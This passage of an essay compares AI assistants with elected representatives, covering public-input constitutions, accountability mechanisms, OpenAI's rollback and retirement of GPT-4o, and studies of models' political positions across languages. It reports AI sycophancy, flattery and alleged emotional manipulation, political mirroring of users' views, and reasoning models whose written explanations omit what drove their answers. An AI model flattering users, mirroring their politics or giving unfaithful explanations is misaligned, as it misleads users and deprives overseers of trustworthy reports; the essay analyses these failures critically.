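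The most obvious misuse is to damage the basic interests of poor and marginalised people. Rubenstein's principle rules out significant damage to any such person's basic interests and requires the expected benefits to poor and marginalised groups to outweigh the harms. A developer would have to consider, for instance, how its assistant's answers about welfare policy might affect people who depend on welfare. Rubenstein concedes that such harm is hard to establish and that careful preparation, such as Global Witness's published survey of seven mining communities, is weak evidence that an organisation has avoided it. A developer's tests before release would be weak evidence for the same reason.

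Organisations can also misuse power by displacing people who have a better claim to speak. ENOUGH and Global Witness shaped the list of speakers at an official meeting on implementing Section 1502, although ENOUGH denies involvement. Rubenstein argues that crowding out Congolese organisations in this way would have been wrong even if the law had worked. This applies to assistants more directly than anything in Montanaro or Salkin. A user who gets a fluent summary of what farmers think may never read what a farmers' union has published. An assistant can reduce the problem by quoting the union and linking to it.

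Rubenstein's third misuse is to cultivate or keep a capacity for arbitrary interference, meaning the power to affect others significantly without being under pressure to consider their interests and preferences. An organisation can be at fault for this even if it never uses the power. By this standard, a developer can be at fault for keeping the ability to quietly change an assistant's position on immigration for all its users.

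Oxfam's work in Ghana shows how the influence of an unelected organisation can be limited. In 2011 Oxfam and three Ghanaian organisations published a report claiming that the national health insurance scheme might cover as few as 18 per cent of the population, while official figures implied 62 per cent. The insurance authority attacked the report, Ghanaians argued about it, and the authority eventually changed how it counted. Nobody had elected Oxfam, but Ghana was a stable democracy with an active civil society, so people there could contradict it. An assistant's answers are harder to challenge, because usually only the user sees them.

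Rubenstein wrote her principles to protect poor and marginalised people, so they offer little to a comfortable user who gets a slanted answer about museum funding. They also do not determine which default position a developer should choose, because an assistant could avoid all of these misuses whether it argued for lower immigration, argued against it or declined to take a side.

### Asking the public

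Developers have tried to involve the public in writing the rules. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledged that a few developers set most of the values in AI models, with little public input. Anthropic normally trains its models on a constitution, a list of principles that it writes itself. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies how the public can shape AI, to produce one with public input. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 American adults took part, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. They used Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, to vote on proposed rules or add their own.

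The public's constitution agreed with Anthropic's in some places and differed in others. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a research paper with the same title as Anthropic's account, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe training a model on the public's version. They believe it was the first language model fine-tuned on collectively sourced public input. It showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on the developer's principles, and did equally well on other tasks. That is a good result, but less bias would not have given the rules more authority over people who disliked them. The exercise was an experiment with a separate model, and the votes did not oblige Anthropic to change its products.

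OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in its Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company showed about 1,000 people in 19 countries prompts on which the best answer was a matter of opinion. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to its interpretation of the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time.

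The 80 per cent figure is weaker support for the rules than it sounds. Participants never commented on the Model Spec itself, and OpenAI chose the prompts. OpenAI says the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules, which could have raised agreement. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. So the rules had less support on political content, where an election would matter most.

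OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. They considered risks that participants judging single answers had little reason to think about, such as whether a looser rule would allow manipulation on a mass scale. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. As a direct result of the process, OpenAI changed the text of the Model Spec in a later release, but it reported no test of how its models' answers changed.

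This is close to how Burke proposed to treat the voters of Bristol. He would give their opinions great weight but use his own judgment. But Burke held his seat because Bristol had elected him, and he lost it when the city no longer supported him. OpenAI used a trustee's discretion without being elected and without voters who could remove it. The company lists legitimacy among the limitations of the work, but it says it worries that people may find the automated steps hard to interpret.

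Later work shows little sign of having gone further. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as something the company is still investing in. The 2026 budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues tested a way to collect opinions on AI policy from more people, but did not set rules for any assistant.

### What could authorise the rules

Asking only 1,000 people need not be a fatal weakness, since some theorists defend choosing decision-makers by lot. British Columbia once asked an assembly of ordinary citizens to design a new electoral system. An elected government set up that assembly and promised in advance to put its proposal to a referendum, which is the important difference from the developers' exercises. For AI, Abiri would similarly require credible representation, proceedings open to review, and a receiving institution that must either adopt the result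 or justify departing from it. OpenAI went some way towards this by publishing its data and giving reasons for declining some changes. But it chose to do so and could stop at any time, so the participants were advising the company.

Abiri proposes that legislatures, regulators or other public bodies adopt the rules for influential AI systems, publish their reasons and renew the rules through public procedures. That could give the rules an authority that users' consent cannot, because an elected legislature has the right to bind people who disagree and must face the voters again. For rules about privacy, or about when an assistant must disclose who is paying for an answer, this would be ordinary lawmaking.

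Letting a parliamentary majority decide an assistant's position on immigration is much harder to defend. Another of Manin's principles is that the governed can form and express political opinions without control by those who govern. A majority that decided what assistants tell people about immigration would influence the opinions on which voters will judge it at the next election. The losers of an election have to obey the winners' laws, but they do not have to let the winners choose the arguments they hear about those laws. Broadcasting rules suggest a way round this. Some countries require broadcasters to cover politics impartially, which limits how they treat a dispute without deciding who is right.

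## Accountability: what replaces the threat of losing office

An impartiality rule for assistants would need someone to enforce it. Voters enforce their expectations of a representative by threatening not to re-elect him, a threat Bristol's voters carried out against Burke in 1780. Users cannot vote an assistant out, and how much they lose by that depends on what the threat of losing office achieves in politics and whether anything else can achieve the same.

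### Giving an account and facing a sanction

Accountability can mean explaining one's decisions or being open to sanction for them, and often one exists without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Jane Mansbridge's example of the United States Supreme Court, whose justices publish reasons for their decisions although voters cannot remove them for bad ones. A member of parliament who never explains a vote can still lose her seat. An assistant is more like the court, because it will explain an answer to any user who asks, but a user who dislikes the explanation can do little except stop using it.

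Political scientists have mostly studied sanctions. In what Mansbridge calls the sanction model, representatives and constituents have conflicting interests, so constituents have to monitor their representative and reward or punish what they see. *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* (Mansbridge 2005) argues that close control has its own drawbacks. Part of her evidence is a 1971 psychology experiment in which people worked on three-dimensional puzzles in three sessions. In the second session, the experimenter paid some people for each puzzle they finished. In the third, with the experimenter out of the room, they did fewer puzzles than people who had never been paid. Mansbridge infers that representatives who already care about the public good will also do worse work under constant monitoring, though solving puzzles is very different from legislating.

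Mansbridge's alternative is the selection model. Constituents look for someone who already wants what they want, for reasons of her own, and then mostly leave her alone. Mansbridge calls such a representative gyroscopic because she sets her own direction. Burke's trustee also acts independently, but he claims to know better than the voters, whereas a gyroscopic representative may be very like them. Voters change what the legislature does by electing her, without changing how she behaves. Mansbridge accepts that real systems mix selection and sanctions, and recommends relying mainly on selection, with some sanctions.

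*A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge, 2008) argues that selection is efficient when representatives face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly. These conditions fit assistants well, since a developer cannot foresee every question and no user sees what an assistant tells the others. But selection also requires a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, and a stable direction. A legislator's convictions may drift, but a developer can replace an assistant's overnight. Mansbridge adds that constituents should be able to keep a representative who suits them, and remove one who does not, fairly easily. Users can easily leave an assistant, but they have no right to keep the one they chose.

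The selection model relies on representatives explaining themselves, and Mansbridge distinguishes two ways of doing so. In narrative accountability, the representative gives reasons and the constituents listen. In deliberative accountability, both sides ask and answer questions to find out whether they still agree and whether the basis for their agreement has changed.

### Who can sanction a developer

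In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005), accountability implies that some people have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Both sides must recognise the standards and the right, so pressure alone does not count. Unlike a veto, accountability operates after the event, although the prospect of a sanction may deter people beforehand.

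Theorists disagree about whether the right to hold an organisation accountable belongs to the people who gave it power or to the people its power affects. Elections suit both views, since citizens choose a government and also live under its laws. The World Bank is a harder case because governments control it while poor people in borrowing countries live with its policies. AI developers are in a similar position, since investors fund them while users and the wider public live with the assistants' answers. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm gains at the expense of outsiders.

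Their article lists seven accountability mechanisms that operate without a world electorate. Each has some counterpart for AI developers.

| Mechanism | Who imposes the sanction | Example from world politics | Counterpart for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | The UN Secretary-General and UN staff | Executives who approve or stop a launch |
| Supervisory | Another organisation with authority over it | Governments on the World Bank's executive board | Regulators |
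| Fiscal | Funders | Countries withholding their UN dues | Governments that buy AI models |
| Legal | Courts | The International Criminal Court | Judges hearing users' lawsuits |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Investors refusing to lend to governments in a crisis | Subscribers who cancel |
| Peer | Similar organisations | A certification body checking Greenpeace's claims against Shell | Rival developers testing each other's models |
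| Public reputational | The wider public and peers | Lost American influence after acting alone | People who post bad answers online |

Hierarchical accountability can work quickly. OpenAI took only days to withdraw the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because the people who decide what to release could also reverse their decision. But the same people had approved the update, and they answer to the company.

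Regulators can act quickly too. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month while OpenAI improved its privacy information and age checks. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. Neither privacy law nor the Act specifies how an assistant should answer a question about immigration. The Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and places extra duties on systems whose makers intend them to influence votes. Ordinary mirroring by a general assistant would probably fall under neither rule.

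Fiscal accountability applies more directly to political answers. A US executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. Under the order, contracts should make vendors that fail to comply pay for removing their models. The order covers only what agencies buy, but it could affect other users too, because a developer may not want to train a separate model for the government. It also lets whichever administration is in office judge what is neutral, which raises the same problem as letting a parliamentary majority choose an assistant's position.

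Courts have begun to hear complaints about assistants' behaviour. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese feature on GPT-4o's supporters, reports that families began suing OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more lawsuits followed together in November, alleging that the model had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. But as Grant and Keohane point out, courts ask only whether the defendant obeyed the law. Someone whom an assistant encouraged to stop taking her medication might have a case, while someone who received a one-sided answer about the fuel tax almost certainly would not.

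Peer accountability is weaker. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from testing each other's models, and Anthropic found some sycophancy in nearly all of them, including its own. Either company could have refused to take part, and neither faced a penalty for the results, so the exercise was closer to giving an account than to being sanctioned.

Public complaints achieved more in April 2025. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) credits users' posts on social media with exposing GPT-4o's flattery. It also explains why such posts will not expose many other faults. The flattery seemed to affect everyone and made funny or alarming screenshots, whereas posts about a dull fault that affects a small group are unlikely to spread.

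Dai and colleagues therefore propose permanent systems for anyone affected by an AI system to report problems. An administrator would look for patterns in the reports and act on them. The administrator might be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outside body. The United States has such a system for vaccines, in which many similar reports can prompt an investigation into a side effect that no single report would establish. As far as Dai and colleagues knew in June 2026, no public system of this kind was in mainstream use for AI. Even a good reporting system might miss political mirroring, because a user sees only her own answer and the fault appears when someone compares several users' answers.

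### Rules that developers publish

Accountability also requires a standard for judging decisions, which officials get from the duties of their office. Grant and Keohane explain that an official who uses independent judgment can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within her powers and served the purpose for which she was given them. A developer holds no office, so the nearest equivalent is the set of rules it publishes for its models.

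OpenAI and Anthropic have published similar rules for how their models should handle contested political questions. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to take an objective point of view by default and not to pursue an agenda of their own. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asked its assistant, Claude, to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Under either set of rules, a user who votes for a party that wants fewer immigrants should get the same evidence on immigration as anyone else.

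Such rules allow a critic to say that an assistant has broken its developer's own standards. OpenAI did this itself in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledging that its Model Spec explicitly discouraged the sycophantic behaviour of the model it had just released. The rule had not stopped the launch, because OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI's own staff then decided what to do about the breach. The company can also rewrite the standard, as it did after consulting the public in 2025, while a member of parliament cannot change the duties of her office by herself.

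### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing the flattering update on 24 April 2025. It trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. The company's tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update.

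The new version of GPT-4o endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on the company's forum, one user objected that there was "no accountability" and asked when people would get to understand the model's day-to-day changes. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when trial users were happy, and to announce subtle changes, which it had not done in April.

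OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, filling a Reddit question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with requests to bring the old model back. The company reversed its decision within 24 hours because of demand from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that only paying subscribers got it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*.

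The users' victory did not last. In late September some of them noticed that a different model answered when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects, even though they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described this as a safety measure. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on the grounds that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Campaigners replied that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically, and that free users could not choose the old model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some subscribers built their own substitutes.

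OpenAI went ahead and withdrew the model on 13 February. Two weeks later more than thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters. By October 2026 a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, but the campaigners had reduced their demands. They first demanded the model's return, then asked OpenAI to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others could run it. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation added that OpenAI should at least promise not to delete them. ITHome reports no reply from the company.

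Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API after February, but the company set 23 October 2026 as the date to retire the oldest version. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says the other versions will end in January 2027.

Retiring the model does not by itself show that OpenAI is unaccountable, because a group of 0.1 per cent would lose an election too. But OpenAI chose the date and the measure of support and produced the only count, and few people would believe a government had won its own election if it had done the same.

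### Whether customers reward mirroring

In April 2025 users protested about a model that flattered them, and in August they demanded the return of a model that The Decoder describes as people-pleasing. These protests are less contradictory than they seem, because the version that returned in August was not the April update and its supporters had several reasons for wanting it. OpenAI says that paying users liked its warmth and needed more time to move creative and other work to a new model. A study of nearly 1,500 posts, which ITHome cites, found that some people depended on GPT-4o for work and others regarded it as a companion.

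The August protest is weak evidence that customers want mirroring, because a friendly assistant can still tell a user that her figures are wrong. OpenAI responded by improving the personality of later models and letting users adjust tone and enthusiasm, which need not affect what an assistant says about immigration. The April trial is better evidence, because users liked a version that turned out to be too agreeable. Once everyone had it, though, the absurd praise and dangerous encouragement were easy to recognise and drew complaints.

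Political mirroring is much harder to recognise. Customers can punish a fault only if they notice it and mind it. A user who thinks immigration should fall has no reason to suspect mirroring when the assistant agrees. If it disagreed, she would notice immediately and might press thumbs-down or try a competitor. Complaints and cancellations therefore penalise disagreement more reliably than mirroring, even if most users want an honest assistant. The larger edge that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for agreeable answers on contested claims is consistent with this. However, they measured choices between answers, and a user may keep using an assistant that sometimes disagrees with her if it writes good code.

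Developers, however, risk their reputations if their assistants are found to mirror users' views. Grant and Keohane note that a media company sells nothing except its credibility, and a developer would suffer if journalists showed its assistant telling supporters of rival parties what each wanted to hear. An employer whose staff hold different views would not want such an assistant either. These pressures depend on outsiders comparing the answers given to different users, which one customer cannot do alone.

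Customers might also openly choose an assistant that mirrors their politics. Voters do something similar under Mansbridge's selection model when they pick a representative who already shares their political direction, and she has no objection to it. But that representative has to argue in a legislature with people whom other voters picked. The assistant reports only to a user who already agrees with it, so it never faces the debate that makes like-minded selection acceptable in politics.

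### Elections are a blunt sanction too

Voters have less control over politicians than a comparison with AI developers might assume. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), argue that elections hold governments to account badly. To use a vote as a sanction, people have to know how a government has performed, distinguish its effects from luck, and vote accordingly. Achen and Bartels find that most people vote out of loyalty to a party or social group. Those who do judge the government give too much weight to economic growth just before the election and blame incumbents for events beyond their control. The book's best-known example is that Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey's beach counties in 1916 after a series of shark attacks. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later checked fatal shark attacks throughout American history and found little evidence that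 they generally affect elections, but the book's wider argument does not depend on this example.

Mansbridge also thinks elections control politicians poorly, but for different reasons. A vote conveys only yes or no, much like a purchase. Campaigns reward distortion, and advisers tell candidates not to answer attacks on their weak points, so voters seldom hear the explanation. The 2004 American presidential campaign cost 718 million dollars, and she thinks it left citizens not much better informed. The need for re-election also tempts politicians to seek short-term gains. GPT-4o is a close parallel, since a thumbs-up conveys as little as a vote and OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for its mistake.

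Elections, which assistants do not face, are therefore an imprecise form of control, but they can remove representatives even when voters have bad reasons. A defeated government hands its powers to its rivals, and a poor voter's ballot counts as much as a rich one's. Mansbridge credits campaigns with giving opponents a motive to uncover what the other side would like to hide. A developer that loses subscribers loses money, but it continues to write the rules for the users who stay. Free users have the least influence. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, for example, it did so only for subscribers.

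If Achen and Bartels are right, voters' ability to punish bad judgment is a weak reason to let politicians use their own judgment. That weakens the argument that assistants may not use theirs because users cannot punish them. Mansbridge's defence of independent representatives relies much more on voters choosing well and on representatives explaining themselves than on the threat of punishment, so it matters whether an assistant can explain its judgments.

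### Asking an assistant for its reasons

Suppose an assistant recommends a higher fuel tax and the user asks why. The assistant mentions emissions and public revenue, and answers her follow-up questions for as long as she likes. Few members of parliament would do as much for one constituent. On the surface, this meets Mansbridge's standard for narrative accountability, and perhaps for deliberative accountability.

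However, an assistant's explanation may not report what produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. These models are from early 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a user cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it reports what produced the answer.

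AI assistants, like politicians, can give reasons that are not their real ones. The stated reasons may still be good, and the user can check whether a fuel tax reduces emissions regardless of why the assistant brought it up. That may be enough to judge the tax, but it is not enough to judge the assistant, because deliberative accountability is supposed to reveal whether the two sides still agree and on what grounds. If the assistant favoured the tax because the user had mentioned voting for a green party, a list of sound arguments would hide that from her. Rivals and reporters can compare a politician's reasons with years of votes, while the user has only her own conversations.

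The user's replies also have little effect. A constituent who persuades her representative may change his vote on a bill, but a user who persuades an assistant may change only the rest of the conversation and, if it keeps a memory of her, later ones. Other users will still get the old answer. An assistant that gives way may also just be sycophantic. The exchange has the form of deliberative accountability, but only the developer can act on what she said beyond her own conversations.

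Developers can explain their models' behavior better than the models can. On 2 May 2025, OpenAI described the training change and the testers' doubts, which users could not have learned by asking GPT-4o. This was narrative accountability, because OpenAI decided when to explain and which questions to answer.

Mansbridge's proposals for making governments explain themselves to citizens could also apply to developers. If enough citizens signed a petition, the officials responsible for an unpopular policy would have to explain it and answer questions at a public hearing. An ombudsman could also take up complaints from groups and would have to tell them how the problem arose. She offered these ideas as experiments, and a hearing would not let users overturn a decision. But under such a rule, the people who signed the GPT-4o petition could have made OpenAI explain how it arrived at the 0.1 per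 cent figure.

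## Constituency: one district or one user at a time

The people who signed the GPT-4o petition had to find one another first, whereas the state has already grouped voters into districts. *The Concept of Constituency* (Rehfeld 2005) defines an electoral constituency as the people who are eligible to vote for a particular representative. Rehfeld sets aside a looser sense of the word, in which a gun owner who cannot vote for a legislator is still her constituent if she looks after his interests, and a firm's customers are its constituency. An assistant's users form a constituency only in this looser sense, and its membership changes whenever someone opens or closes an account.

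### What a boundary does

A district boundary determines whose opinions a representative has to weigh, so politicians care where it is drawn. Rehfeld quotes a congressional aide who described redrawing two neighbouring districts. The aide and a counterpart knelt over a map on an office floor and bargained block by block, and the aide refused to give up a block that his side had won with 70 per cent. An assistant's constituency has no boundary to move, so nobody can rig it this way.

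Every vote in a district counts once, but nothing guarantees that users' opinions of an AI assistant carry equal weight. If a developer trains on thumbs-up ratings, someone who rates forty answers a day probably has more influence on the next version than someone who rates none.

A district's representative also has to take one position on her constituents' conflicting demands, since she has a single vote on each bill. On Rehfeld's reading, Madison wanted large, mixed districts for the House of Representatives so that no local interest could dominate one. Rehfeld values mixed districts because they make a representative justify herself to people who disagree with one another.

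### A dam and a hundred voters

In a district of 100 voters, 60 want the government to build a dam and 40 do not. Their legislator has one vote, so she can agree with at most 60 of them. If the same 100 people each ask an assistant whether the dam is a good idea, it can tell 60 of them yes and 40 of them no, and so agree with everyone. In general, if a share $p$ of people favour a proposal, a single common answer agrees with at most a share

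$$\max(p,\,1-p)$$

of them. This is never less than half, and it reaches 1 only if they are unanimous. Separate answers can agree with all of them whatever $p$ is.

The assistant has to know what each person thinks, though. If it identifies users' opinions correctly a share $a$ of the time, it agrees with a share $a$ of them, so separate answers do better than a common answer only if $a$ exceeds the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. In the Brazilian study of policy choices, the best model was right about 77 per cent of the time. At that rate an assistant would agree with about 77 of the 100 voters on the dam, compared with 60 for a common answer. But if 90 of the voters wanted the dam, saying yes to everyone would do better. When users state their opinions, the assistant does not need to guess.

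Agreeing with people does not give them what they want. After the assistant has agreed with all 100 voters, the legislator's vote will still help decide whether the valley gets a dam, and at least 40 voters will be disappointed either way.

A delegate who follows opinion must therefore combine many opinions into one position and then act against the people who disagree with it. Even Cruger, who promised to obey Bristol's instructions, could do so only if somebody first turned thousands of opinions into one instruction. An assistant can follow each user's opinion without combining it with anyone else's. A delegate can defend her vote to the 40 by saying that she counted them equally and more people were on the other side. That defence supports majority rule but gives no reason to mirror each person separately.

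### What goes missing without aggregation

A legislator who stands to lose 40 votes has a reason to ask why those voters object. If most of them farm land that the reservoir would flood, she might support a lower dam or compensation for the farmers. The arithmetic above would count a lower dam as matching nobody's view, because it was nobody's first choice, yet most of the district might accept it. An assistant that mirrors its users has no reason to look for such a compromise, since both sides are already content with its answers.

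The 40 also learn from the result that they lost, how many of their neighbours disagree, and that they would need to persuade eleven of them to win next time. Many voters have this experience. Rehfeld notes that in 1996 the losing side won at least a third of the vote in 249 American congressional races, 57 per cent of the total. Opponents of the dam who have heard only agreement from an assistant may be more surprised by the result and more likely to suspect cheating.

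Voters whose candidate lost can still look to other representatives. If their own member votes for a dam that local farmers oppose, a member from another district may speak against it. Mansbridge calls this surrogate representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When an assistant talks with a user who wants the dam, nobody will speak for the farmers unless the assistant does.

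Some electoral systems already partly resemble the assistant's situation. Under proportional representation, voters form a party's constituency by voting for it, so "each representative has a unanimous constituency", as Dennis Thompson, cited by Rehfeld, puts it. Rehfeld compares constituencies by how mixed and stable they are and how freely people can choose them. The table adds a constituency of one user to his comparison.

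| Constituency | Range of opinions | Stability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial district | Usually mixed | Changes as people move and politicians redraw the lines | Little, short of moving house |
| A party's voters under proportional representation | Similar | Fairly stable, because most people keep their politics | Any party on the ballot |
| Random district, as Rehfeld proposes | As mixed as the nation | Permanent | None |
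| One user of an assistant | One person's | The user can leave at any time | Free, unless an employer or school chose the assistant |

Rehfeld favours random districts, to which the state would assign each citizen for life. He wants them to be permanent so that the people who judge a representative are the same people who chose her. He wants them mixed because good deliberation needs disagreement, and he objects that proportional representation brings disagreement into the legislature by removing it from the constituency. Under proportional representation, the parties at least have to argue with each other in parliament. An assistant that mirrors its users removes disagreement from each conversation, and there is no parliament where its answers to different users are debated.

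*Two Concepts of Constituency* (2015) criticises Rehfeld for conflating the electoral roll, on which the state places voters, with the bloc that forms when voters and candidates talk to one another. An assistant's users start with neither a roll nor a bloc. The GPT-4o campaigners did form a bloc, but they had no candidate to elect.

### What could stand in for the nation

Burke would have objected to deciding on the dam by counting preferences. He denied that Parliament was "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests", so he would have asked whether the dam was good for the nation, whatever the 60 wanted. A nation may not have a single interest, but Burke could at least say which nation he meant.

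Deciding whose interests to put first is much harder for an assistant than for an elected representative. Suppose a dam on a river that crosses a border would help farmers upstream but leave farmers in the next country short of water. A member of the upstream parliament can put her own nation first and expect the other country's government to defend its farmers. An assistant answers people in both countries. If it argued for each country's interest to that country's citizens, it would be an ambassador for both sides, with no congress where the two sides could meet.

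An assistant's constituency could be the user's own country. This works well for questions of law, since someone asking whether she may build on a flood plain needs the rules that apply to her. But an opinion on public health insurance that is ordinary in Britain is disputed in the United States, and an assistant can't tell a user's country from her language alone. Somebody would also have to define each country's political centre, and governments are interested in doing so. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to localization*, governments consistently ask for AI they can build with the company, not just a translated product. OpenAI has been piloting a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that includes the local curriculum, which seems harmless.

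A planned version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates raises more serious doubts. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes plans to restrict its content in line with Emirati law and social values. It cites a Semafor report in which a person involved said that a key goal was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". OpenAI planned to keep offering its global version there too, changed only to comply with Emirati law. Burke expected the national interest to emerge from argument in an elected parliament, though few people could vote for its members. In the UAE, a government that its citizens cannot vote out would decide what counted as the national view.

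An AI assistant's constituency could also be everybody. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared the opinions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with those of people in many countries. The model's scores were similar for the six countries it matched best, which suggests that it had learned an average view across countries rather than any one country's. An average may not match the opinion of any country. If nine in ten people in an upstream country want a dam and one in ten in the downstream country do, the average is an even split, which describes neither country.

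Rehfeld's random districts suggest a better approach. Because each district would be a small copy of the nation, a representative who tried to please her own voters would have to consider everyone's interests. A developer could similarly ask whether an answer would be fair to a random cross-section of people as well as to the user. The developer would still have to decide which population to sample, but the user's question often makes this clear. For a national tax, the population is mainly the country that would pay it, and for the dam it is people on both sides of the border. An assistant can then meet part of Burke's demand by at least telling the upstream user what the dam would do downstream.

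### One default position for every electorate

An assistant could avoid mirroring by giving every user its default position, but that creates the opposite problem. Take two districts of 100 voters, one with 80 in favour of a dam and the other with 30. Two legislators who each follow their local majority agree with 80 and 70 voters, or 150 out of 200. A single answer for both districts agrees with at most 110. For any number of districts, where district $i$ contains a share $w_i$ of the voters and a share $p_i$ of its voters are in favour,

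$$1 \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i \max(p_i,\,1-p_i) \;\ge\; \max(\bar p,\,1-\bar p)$$

where $\bar p$ is the share in favour overall. The terms give the most agreement possible with a separate answer for each person, one answer per district and one answer for everybody. In the example they are 1, 0.75 and 0.55.

Everybody should get the same answer to a factual question, such as how much land the dam would flood. Uniform answers are more worrying on contested questions, because a developer's mistake in choosing a default would reach every electorate that uses its assistant, while a legislator's mistake affects one vote among hundreds.

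Switching assistants may not give a user a very different political view. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave a Swiss voting questionnaire to 66 models from five countries and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council. The models clustered in a narrow region, somewhat left of the parliament's centre. Leading models from 19 families averaged 92.3 in agreement with one another, where 100 means identical answers, while politicians from the same party averaged 88.6. Neither a model's country of origin nor whether its weights were open predicted its position. Barmettler calls this a "diversity illusion", because a user who consults American, Chinese and French assistants may think she has heard three independent opinions.

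The models were less alike on actual legislation. Barmettler also gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of the time in the main version of the test, so the comparison covers the other eight. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large on 8, while none of the others differed significantly from an even split. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision on 98 per cent of the votes and Grok on 60 per cent. Some models may have memorised the results from their training data. Those with known release dates did not do significantly worse on votes held after those dates, but there were few such votes.

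Language also affected the answers, but not in a way that would suit different electorates. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 per cent of the referendums, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 94 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 50 per cent for Mistral Large. Mistral answered yes to 17 per cent of the proposals in German. In Romansh it refused to answer 42 per cent of them and answered yes to 82 per cent of the rest. German-speaking and French-speaking cantons vote differently, but the gaps between the models' German and French answers did not follow the gaps between the cantons. If a Romansh speaker gets a different answer from her German-speaking neighbour, it therefore probably does not represent Romansh speakers any better.

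In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) treat language groups as constituencies that one company serves and that cannot see each other's answers. They gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, in English, Spanish and French. Every model stayed on the same side of the economic axis in all three languages, and 14 of the 15 results fell on the same side of the social axis. But GPT-5.2 shifted by about 1.7 points in French on the economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10, and the much older GPT-3.5 shifted 4.8 points in the opposite direction. Switching from English to another language reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, though some of those pairs were almost tied. Most of the clear shifts persisted with a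 new translation of the questionnaire.

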